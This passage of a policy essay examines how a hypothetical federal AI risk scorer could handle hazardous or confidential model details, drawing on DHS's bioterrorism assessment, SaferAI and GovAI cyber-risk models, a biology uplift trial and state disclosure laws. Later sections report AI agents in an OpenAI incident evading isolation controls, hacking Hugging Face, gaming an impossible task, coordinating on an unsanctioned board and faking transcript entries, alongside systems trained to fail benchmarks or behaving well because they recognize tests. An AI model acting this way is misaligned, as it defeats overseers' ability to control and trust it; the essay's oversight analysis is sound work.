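The committee also objected to reporting risks as shares. It pointed out that if a new detector cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of DHS's figures would change. DHS answered that the White House had wanted relative rankings and that staff could remove the scaling with the "push of a button."

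DHS and the committee also disagreed about whether DHS had explained the scaling. DHS quoted a passage stating that it had divided each risk by the total, while the committee complained that DHS had never given the total. Both were right, but the committee needed the total to recover the original figures, and it concluded that nobody could reproduce any of the assessment's scaled results without that number. Secrecy doesn't explain the omission, because the figures would have been classified with or without the scaling.

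DHS's report also lacked a complete mathematical model showing how each input led to each result, so even people allowed to read the secret report couldn't at first follow the calculation from beginning to end. DHS wrote one after the committee asked for it.

### The dispute as outsiders saw it

DHS received the draft of the review in January 2008 to check it for secrets, and also sent back its technical rebuttal. The council published the final report that September.

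DHS complained that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. The committee had criticized a model of how disease spreads from person to person as too complex for the available data, but DHS said that in 2006 it had used that kind of model for only the six contagious agents and a different one for the other 22. DHS also showed that passages in the draft closely matched an email from an outside epidemiologist, who had heard most of one presentation about plans for the 2008 assessment. The committee kept the recommendation in its final report.

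An outsider can compare the email with the passages DHS quoted from the draft and see that DHS had a point about the wording, but without access to the 2006 model she can't tell whether the criticism was fair despite that. DHS noted that the scientists who peer-reviewed the committee's report also weren't allowed to see the classified assessment and had to rely on the committee's description of it.

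The committee recommended complete documentation, "sufficient for scientific peer review," and a panel of senior experts to oversee the corrections, but it did not ask DHS to publish the model. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the report, says the 2006 assessment met none of the committee's 13 recommendations. The committee wrote those recommendations to fix the assessment's faults, so the result is less damning than it sounds.

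In its public response, DHS promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions. It said that the 2008 edition already included wider economic, environmental and agricultural damage, and that it planned to study other ways of modeling terrorists' decisions. But it kept reporting risks as shares, using a version of the method that a committee member had helped to improve. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes for 2008 would alter the committee's assessment. The public could not check either side's account of the new edition.

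### What expert review can replace

| | Nuclear plant models | Bioterrorism assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who could check the model? | The regulator's staff, invited industry experts, and owners using their own models | The council's committee, but not the scientists who peer-reviewed its report |
| Did reviewers find problems? | Yes, and staff made the high-priority improvements | Yes, but DHS admitted only one error and said it was harmless |
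| Could the public judge a dispute? | Only about general methods | Only in part: the wrong formula, but not its effect on the results |
| Why was the model secret? | Security: it shows which parts matter most to a plant's safety | DHS classified its report as secret, but later declassified portions |

Expert reviewers found real problems in both cases, so outsiders can help improve a model that isn't public. But they need the full documentation. The bioterrorism committee had a much better impression of the assessment from briefings than it did after reading the report. Secrecy doesn't justify poor documentation, because an agency can document every step for the people it allows to see the model.

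Expert review is a weaker substitute when the reviewers and the agency disagree. The public then has to decide whom to trust without seeing the evidence. The reviewers may also be wrong, as DHS said they were about the disease model. A second group of experts with full access to the 2006 model could have reported publicly which side was right. The Academies' peer reviewers might have done this if they had been allowed to read it.

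The agency can also release more of the evidence. DHS judged parts of the secret report safe to declassify, including the faulty formula, which anyone can now test with a calculator. It might also have been able to publish how much each agent's ranking changed with the correct formula, perhaps without naming the agents. *Addressing Bioterrorism in a Changing Scientific and Security Context* (Berger, Moss and Shaw, 2023) is a similar case, a shortened public account of a workshop whose full proceedings are classified.

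Plant owners' own models give the nuclear regulator a regular check that DHS didn't have. DHS ran a simpler analysis alongside its main model and said it confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the rankings, but DHS was responsible for both. The SPAR models have drawn less criticism, though the owners' models may not be the reason. The 2010 reviewers examined only two SPAR models, with the industry's help, and much of the evidence that the models are sound comes from the regulator itself. A committee as independent as the one that reviewed DHS might have found more to criticize.

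## Which parts of an AI risk model would be hazardous to publish

Suppose Congress set up an office to score AI risk roughly as CBO scores bills. If a developer claimed that its new system adds almost nothing to the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, the office would publish its own estimate. This AI risk scorer would share the nuclear regulator's problem, because parts of its model could help someone cause the harm it estimates.

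No such office exists, and nobody seems to have published a concrete proposal for one, though a few proposals come fairly close. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a Department of Energy program to evaluate AI systems that exceed a threshold of computing power, and developers of those systems would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Their bill also requires that Congress receive a recommendation within 360 days on permanent federal oversight, which could include a new agency, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that independent organizations should test AI products, while CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center, should work with other agencies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

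The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI to do more evaluations for catastrophic risk. The expanded center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year. For comparison, Swagel requested $75.8 million for all of CBO in 2026.

These proposals are mainly about testing AI systems and deciding which ones are acceptable. A scorer would only estimate how much harm to expect from a system and, like CBO, leave the decision to someone else.

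### From an AI system's abilities to expected damage

To make that estimate, the scorer would need a model of how an AI system's abilities lead to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI, describes how to build one. Analysts start with a scenario that specifies who attacks whom and how. They break the scenario into quantities they can estimate, and first estimate each one for attackers who don't use AI. They then choose an indicator of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a system with that score. Finally, they combine the answers, along with the experts' uncertainty.

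Leaving out the uncertainty, the calculation is:

*Expected yearly damage = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success*

An attack usually has to get through several stages, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that it passed the earlier ones.

For example, suppose 20 groups are willing to carry out some attack, and each has a 5 percent chance of trying in a given year. That gives one attempt a year on average. An attempt has to get through three stages, with chances of 50, 20 and 10 percent, so 1 percent of attempts succeed. If a successful attack does $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If an AI system raises the chance of passing the second stage to 40 percent, the chance of success doubles to 2 percent and the expected damage rises to $200 million a year.

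| | Without AI | With AI | Increase in success with AI if attackers could always pass this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Stage two | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 times |
| Stage three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 times |
| All three | 1 percent | 2 percent | |

These numbers are invented, and the stages have no names because the arithmetic is the same for any attack.

### What the total hides

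The scorer could publish the $200 million or the 2 percent with little danger, as with a nuclear plant's overall risk. Many combinations of stage probabilities multiply to 2 percent, including 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, so the total doesn't reveal how likely each stage is.

An attacker would learn much more from the stage values. He would see that stage three is the bottleneck, so he should spend his money there, and that he should use AI for stage two. Finding the bottleneck is one of the main reasons to build a model like this. Murray and colleagues want developers to direct their safeguards at it, and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of a cyberattack in which moving through a large codebase is the hardest step.

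Hiding only the bottleneck wouldn't work, because anyone could recover it by division (0.02 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.1), as with the rival firm's sales in the earlier tax example. Extra totals could also give a stage away. If the scorer announced that the developer could halve the risk by stopping its system from helping with one particular task, readers would know which stage AI had made easier.

Honest readers lose a lot when the scorer hides the stages. Suppose the developer announces a safeguard that stops its system from helping with stage one. Because the system only helped with stage two, the safeguard wouldn't reduce the estimate, but a reader who knew only the totals couldn't tell. A scientist with good evidence about stage two also couldn't substitute her own value and see how the result changed.

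Other losses are easier to avoid. In this example, the scorer assumed that attackers would try as often as before, even though their chance of success had doubled. If the better odds led them to try twice as often, the expected damage would be $400 million. A reader would notice the assumption if the scorer published the formula and the number of attempts, and an attacker would learn little from either.

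### Scenarios, damage and experts' reasons

Other parts of the model besides the stage values could also help an attacker. A list of scenarios is fairly harmless if it describes attacks that have already happened, but a new scenario could give someone the idea for an attack. Damage figures are safe to publish for a single scenario, but a ranking of many scenarios by damage could show an attacker which one to choose. The government's bioterrorism assessment included a similar ranking, of biological agents by expected deaths.

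The number of groups considering an attack is probably the safest part of the model to publish, unless it comes from secret intelligence. An attacker gains little from learning that 19 other groups are considering one too.

The experts' reasons may be more dangerous than their numbers. An attacker who reads that stage three has a 10 percent chance of success knows where he'll probably fail. If he also reads that most people fail there because of a particular mistake, he knows what to avoid. When CBO shows how it produced a score, a written explanation reveals the least and released code reveals more. The order could be reversed for an AI risk model, because code that multiplies three numbers is harmless without the numbers, while a good explanation of why attackers fail at stage three might be the most hazardous thing in the scorer's files.

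The scorer might also need to estimate access, the chance that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards and can use all of the system's capabilities. Publishing this estimate would reassure the public if it were low, but would alert attackers to a weakness before the developer had fixed it if it were high.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Researchers have already published a good deal of this material for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to spying by the most capable states. It divides each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges, and moving between computers.

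SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes an exercise that used two public benchmarks to measure AI systems' abilities. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how attackers would do with AI systems that could solve increasingly difficult tasks, discussed their answers, and estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates to cover just one scenario, a criminal group's ransomware attack on a small firm. The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

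For the other eight scenarios, an AI system gave the estimates while playing five different experts, and a human expert looked for implausible values. When the researchers tried both methods on the ransomware scenario, the AI's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and it predicted a much smaller overall increase in risk.

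In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled risk was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than with no AI. The exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, where the estimated risk fell, though this may not reflect a real decrease. Murray and colleagues think it fell partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers, and partly because the experts gave narrower ranges than those in the no-AI baseline, which lowered the average. The researchers advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions.

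SaferAI published findings about bottlenecks. In the small-firm scenario, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining higher privileges than moving between computers. With the AI of late 2025, moving between computers became harder than gaining privileges. The paper's main text doesn't mention the researchers withholding anything because it could help attackers. An appendix contains a full baseline model for the small-firm scenario. SaferAI has also released the code for its simulated experts and promised to release all nine models.

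This openness is probably reasonable for cyberattacks. The researchers complain that attackers rarely disclose their failures, so they already know much more than the public about where attacks go wrong. Defenders would therefore learn more from a published estimate of each stage than experienced attackers would, though a beginner might still learn something.

SaferAI is now applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the same argument is much weaker. Very few people have attempted a biological attack, so a would-be attacker can't rely on his own experience or a criminal market to learn where attempts fail. A careful estimate of each stage could be the best information he has.

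### A newer model of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the research organization GovAI, were just as open about a bottleneck in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They studied worms that spread between computers by themselves and destroy data. They concluded that the hardest part of making one is developing an "elite exploit", code that can take control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. Much of their evidence is well known. In 2017 a group leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging worms in history.

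The report gives figures for most of the other parts of a risk model too. It estimates that there are about a million hobbyist hackers and about five states in the most capable category. It puts the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, and suggests that the worst versions of those attacks could have cost around $100 billion. The model implies that if AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. GovAI has also published a baseline for total cybercrime losses in *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*.

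The worm estimates came from a small survey, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. They broadly agreed about the size of the risk but disagreed substantially about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers were. Publishing only the total would have hidden both disagreements.

### The biology trial

A biology study shows that a scorer could publish an important input without publishing instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety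 filters turned off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. When the researchers pooled the results for all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

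A scorer could put that estimate into its model. In the invented example, if AI multiplied the chance of passing stage two by 1.42 instead of 2, the expected damage would be $142 million a year. The range of 0.74 to 2.62 would give $74 million to $262 million, compared with $100 million without AI. If the scorer applied the 1.42 to all three stages, the expected damage would be about $286 million. That would probably be a mistake, since the trial's estimate for completing all three core tasks was only about 1.3. If the scorer published how it had used the trial, an outsider could spot the mistake without seeing any stage values.

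Checking this input wouldn't require a protocol. Hong and colleagues published their success criteria, results and analysis code. They gave participants goals instead of methods, used a harmless virus, and designed tasks that didn't connect into a single project. An advisory board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the study and approved it. The paper reports success rates for each task, so the board evidently thought some stage values were safe to release, at least for beginners doing harmless versions of the work.

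The trial is also a good reason to make inputs public. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. A scorer that relied on either pair of figures would have assumed that AI more than doubled the chance of success. If the scorer had published that assumption, anyone could now challenge it with the trial's data.

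The trial alone can't determine the scorer's estimate, though. Real attackers might have more skill, more time and newer AI systems, but they would also have to find their own laboratory and materials, which the trial provided. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. The scorer would have to decide how far to adjust 1.4 for these differences, and it could publish the adjustment as openly as Hong and colleagues published their results.

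### Everything, coarse values or only results

AI researchers have long chosen how much of their work to publish. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out that few always release a system that others can run, and that many leave out details needed for a straightforward replication. A scorer could do the same with its model.

SaferAI favors publishing everything. It argues that experts can say exactly where they disagree only if they see specific numbers. It cites as precedent WASH-1400, a study of reactor accidents that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Critics attacked the study, and the Commission partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic ones regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with minor failures.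 However, the Commission now keeps its models of individual plants secret, so the precedent doesn't support complete openness.

A compromise is to publish the model's structure but remove the dangerous values or make them less precise, for example by giving ranges. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates developers partly on whether they publish their risk models "with potentially dangerous information redacted". Murray and colleagues describe another group's method that sorts probabilities into bands, each spanning about a factor of ten.

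Bands work badly for the stages in the invented example. If the scorer reported that each stage had a chance of between 10 and 100 percent, the overall chance of success could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 percent. Readers would not see the improvement in stage two from 0.2 to 0.4, because both values fall in the same band. Narrower bands would show the improvement, but they would also reveal that stage three was the hardest. The scorer would do better to publish the exact combined chance for all the stages, 2 percent, along with the number of attempts and the damage.

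| What the scorer publishes | What a reader could test | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the stages' names and the experts' reasons | Every number | Which stage is hardest, why, and where AI helps |
| The formula, one attempt a year, a 2 percent chance of success and $10 billion of damage | The arithmetic, the number of attempts and the damage | That few attempts succeed |
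| Only the result, $200 million a year | Whether the total is plausible | Almost nothing |

Publishing only the result would be enough for some purposes. US aviation rules, for instance, require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and a regulator could compare a scorer's total with a similar limit. But a developer whose total exceeded the limit would have no way to find any mistake the scorer had made.

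Hiding the stages matters less if they don't make the estimate more accurate. A commenter on SaferAI's post guessed that asking experts directly about total damage would be more accurate than multiplying many small estimates. He pointed out that estimating by stage misses effects such as attackers trying more often when attacks pay well. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total can't show where the risk comes from. It hasn't tested which approach is more accurate, but it hopes to use both.

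What the scorer should publish probably depends on the type of attack. For common cyberattacks, the scorer could publish nearly everything, because experienced attackers already know the stages. For biological attacks, it should combine the stages and keep the experts' reasons secret, but publish the formula, the number of attempts, and any trial that a careful board has cleared.

### Tuning an AI system to the model

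Developers could exploit a published model even if no attacker did. In SaferAI's cyber models, an AI system's benchmark results determine the risk estimate, and anyone can download the benchmarks. Suppose the scorer set stage two at 0.4 for any system that could solve a particular test task and 0.2 for any system that couldn't. A developer could train its system to fail that task, which would lower the model's estimate of expected damage from $200 million to $100 million. If the system could still solve similar problems for an attacker, the real risk would not change.

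Developers might find it especially easy to tune their systems to SaferAI's models, because the models represent a system's ability by the hardest task it can solve. SaferAI also reports that its small-firm risk estimate is much more sensitive to BountyBench than to Cybench, so a developer would know which benchmark to concentrate on. A developer that made its system worse at the whole skill would have reduced the risk, which is what the scorer wants, but it is difficult to tell such a system from one that has only learned to fail the test.

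The scorer could use secret tasks to distinguish systems that lack an ability from systems that hide it. It could announce that stage two depends on a system's ability to exploit software flaws and publish a few examples, but use different flaws in the real test and replace them regularly. A system that failed the public tasks but solved the secret ones would be suspected of failing on purpose. The scorer would therefore have a reason to hide the test questions even if it published every stage value. Secret questions would make the estimate harder to replicate, but the scorer could release each set after retiring it.

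### How quickly hidden values go out of date

The values for what AI adds go out of date fastest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, solved about 20 percent of Cybench's tasks. By October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved at least 55 percent. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed people about when AI would let many more hackers develop elite exploits. The median expert chose 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at this work, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates "now appear conservative".

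Other values also change, but more slowly. SaferAI took much of its data on attacks without AI from the previous two or three years, and Murray and colleagues warn that sources more than a year old may not describe current cybercrime. The hands-on parts of biology may change more slowly than software. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system.

A value can be too old for scoring and still be dangerous to publish. Suppose that a year later, a new AI system raises stage two from 0.4 to 0.6 and leaves stage three at 0.1. The old estimate of the total risk is now wrong, but stage three is still the bottleneck, so publishing the old model would help an attacker. If the new system instead raises stage three to 0.8 and leaves stage two at 0.4, stage three becomes the easiest, and an attacker who relied on the old values would work on the wrong problem.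 The scorer should therefore check whether the bottleneck has moved before releasing hidden values, rather than automatically release them all after two years.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that a value is old. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac left its parameters unchanged for years even though they were public, and a scorer could more easily neglect hidden ones. The scorer could reduce this risk by publishing the date and type of source for each hidden value. For example, it could say that stage two came from a survey of nine experts in October 2025. That wouldn't help an attacker, but other readers could see that the experts had answered before Claude Mythos existed.

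## How an AI risk scorer could use developers' confidential data

An AI risk scorer could ask experts where attacks tend to fail, but only a developer knows how often its filters miss a dangerous request or how its unreleased systems behave. The developer may keep this secret for reasons that have little to do with attackers. CBO also needs confidential data, such as drug rebates and tax returns, but Congress has given it a legal right to much of what it needs. A new scorer would not have that right unless Congress granted it.

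### What the scorer would need

| What the scorer needs | What it would do with it | Why a developer might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Results of unreleased evaluations | Estimate how much a system improves an attacker's chances | Trade secrets: rivals could learn what its next system can do |
| Usage and incident logs | Count attempts at misuse, and cases where a system broke its instructions | Users' privacy, and legal exposure if the logs show that someone came to harm |
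| Tests of safeguards | Estimate how often an attacker gets past them | Security |
| Access to the systems themselves | Repeat the developer's tests or run new ones | Security, because someone might steal the system, and trade secrets |

These reasons are separate from the danger of helping an attacker. A better training method might be very valuable to a rival but useless to an attacker, and the reverse would be true of a list of requests that a filter misses. The scorer should treat the two kinds of secret differently. It could publish a trade secret once rivals had caught up, and it could replace users' conversations with counts, but a detail that helps attackers might stay dangerous for years. Legal exposure is the weakest reason for keeping something from a scorer, since the scorer is looking for logs that show harm.

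Test results alone can mislead a scorer about a safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's systems. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so Anthropic had no record of suspicious conversations apart from the raw transcripts.

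The invented example from the previous section shows how much such a gap could matter. There, an AI system raised expected damage from $100 million a year to $200 million. If a filter stops 90 percent of attackers from getting the system's help, and the added damage falls in proportion, the total drops to $110 million. If one attacker in ten uses a channel that the filter doesn't cover, the total is $119 million, and if they all do, it is back to $200 million. A scorer who saw only the filter's test results would publish $110 million in all three cases.

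### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53 is the first US state law that requires large developers to report on catastrophic risk. It has been in force since January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a system using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new system, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

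Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its systems internally. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law. A federal scorer couldn't count on seeing them either, because the law that requires them lets California share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the federal government but doesn't mention sharing the summaries.

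The incident reports would also leave out much of what a scorer wants. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident apply only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. One definition covers a system that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Near misses might therefore go unreported, and a scorer would have to learn mainly from them because catastrophes are so rare.

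A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Avoiding legal exposure is not a permitted reason, and protecting users' privacy is one only when another law requires it. The statute does not assign anyone to check whether a redaction was necessary.

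An earlier, stronger version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis. Amendments made the assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature.

Illinois has adopted the audits that California dropped. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement begins in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The bill also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's summary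 (*IL SB0315*, 2026). Cooley sees this as a broader move from disclosure toward verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

A compliance audit wouldn't give a scorer everything it needs, however. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test whether a system helps with cyberattacks, and the developer runs a poor test. An auditor could truthfully report that the developer had followed its framework, even though the risk estimate based on the test would be wrong.

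New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect in January 2027, does not require an audit. Otherwise, the Illinois law closely follows California's law and the amended New York one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on the regulator. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest systems and publish at most a summary, from which they can remove sensitive details.

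### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

Some developers have voluntarily shown outsiders more than these laws require. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In the pilot review, METR (2025) saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts. In February 2026, Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low but not negligible".

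METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) states that the reviewers read five passages redacted from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR considered all five redactions reasonable, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Anthropic had labeled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property, though one of those passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It had labeled the fifth as protecting public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate.

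METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with all of its evidence. It thought Opus 4.6 might behave well in Anthropic's tests because the model recognized them as tests. It also objected that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey as evidence that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

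Anthropic published the original answers in another document, so readers can check that objection. METR believes that Opus 4.6 differs too much from the previous version for that version's good behavior to be reassuring. But readers can't check this view, because METR based it partly on private information about how Anthropic had changed the system's scale and training.

In one case, the private information made METR less worried, because it showed that Anthropic's staff had checked by hand the 4 percent of training environments that an automated scan had missed. But METR also learned that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems, which made METR suspect that others did too.

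Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive material from METR's review or veto the whole document. In the end, METR reworded one minor point. The veto was weakened because METR was free to say throughout that it was doing a review, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

The review improved the evidence that the public saw. Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR has also rejected Anthropic's reasoning more completely. In another report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its systems automating research and development. In May 2026, METR (2026) replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

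### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. During the testing, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. It invited three people from independent groups to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research.

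*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and the contents of an unsanctioned message board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them tasks that nobody could complete as instructed.

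OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation. It chose the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which it had added. The questions didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how the agents' behavior had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The agents had used similar message boards since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the investigation covered neither. The investigators also couldn't query the internal system behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

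OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account, apart from the general terms of the investigation. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. The investigators state at the top that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted. The published account was still longer than OpenAI's own, at 91 pages to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

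The investigators were still able to contradict OpenAI. In July, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal answers to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Readers would need the transcripts to confirm this, although Hugging Face's published timeline lets them confirm that the attack ended on July 13.

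The investigators' most useful check for a future scorer tested whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90 percent of what the agents had done there. Before that, OpenAI had supplied only about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of an intrusion. It provided a much broader set after the investigators pointed out this limitation in a draft.

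Complete records can still be wrong. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, though the investigators found only small experiments. The three investigators couldn't read everything in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents sometimes described misconduct too charitably. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents under investigation.

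Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report posted to the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether it was independent. One argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the investigators again. Others replied that OpenAI had let them come back for more data, and that the public had learned much more than it would have from the company alone. The critic is right that OpenAI held the power. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions. But the public disagreement over the agents' motive suggests that the investigators reached their own view of the evidence they had.

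### What became of the September commitments

Both reviews depended on an invitation to do one job. An embedded evaluator would work inside a developer for longer and might notice an incident as it happened. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

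By early November there was some new access, but no clear sign that either company had kept its promise. METR's website lists a project in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks at OpenAI testing how well it monitors its agents. They found several new weaknesses and published their results on October 22. METR had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic by March, before anyone made the commitments, so the format isn't evidence of a change. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so.

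METR's summaries don't link any of this work to the commitments. Neither company seems to have published terms that say how long an evaluator would stay, what she could see or who would edit her findings, so nobody can say what would count as breaking the commitments.

A project that began before the commitments may be more useful to a scorer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal systems and read their raw reasoning. A scorer would need similar evidence from every developer to compare them fairly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates a second round to August through October.

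### Compelling disclosure and punishing leaks

Congress could give the scorer a legal right to developers' data, as it gave CBO a legal right to data, and set penalties for staff who leak it. The scorer could then choose its own dates and questions without depending on developers to invite it back. One of the LessWrong commenters wanted this kind of access after serious incidents, modeled on the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

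A fine might not be enough to make a developer comply. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The scorer could add pressure by assuming the worst plausible value for anything a developer withheld. In the earlier example, it would publish $200 million until the developer provided evidence that its filter worked, and $110 million afterwards. A developer with a good filter would then want to share its tests, and readers might suspect that a developer who withheld them had a weak filter.

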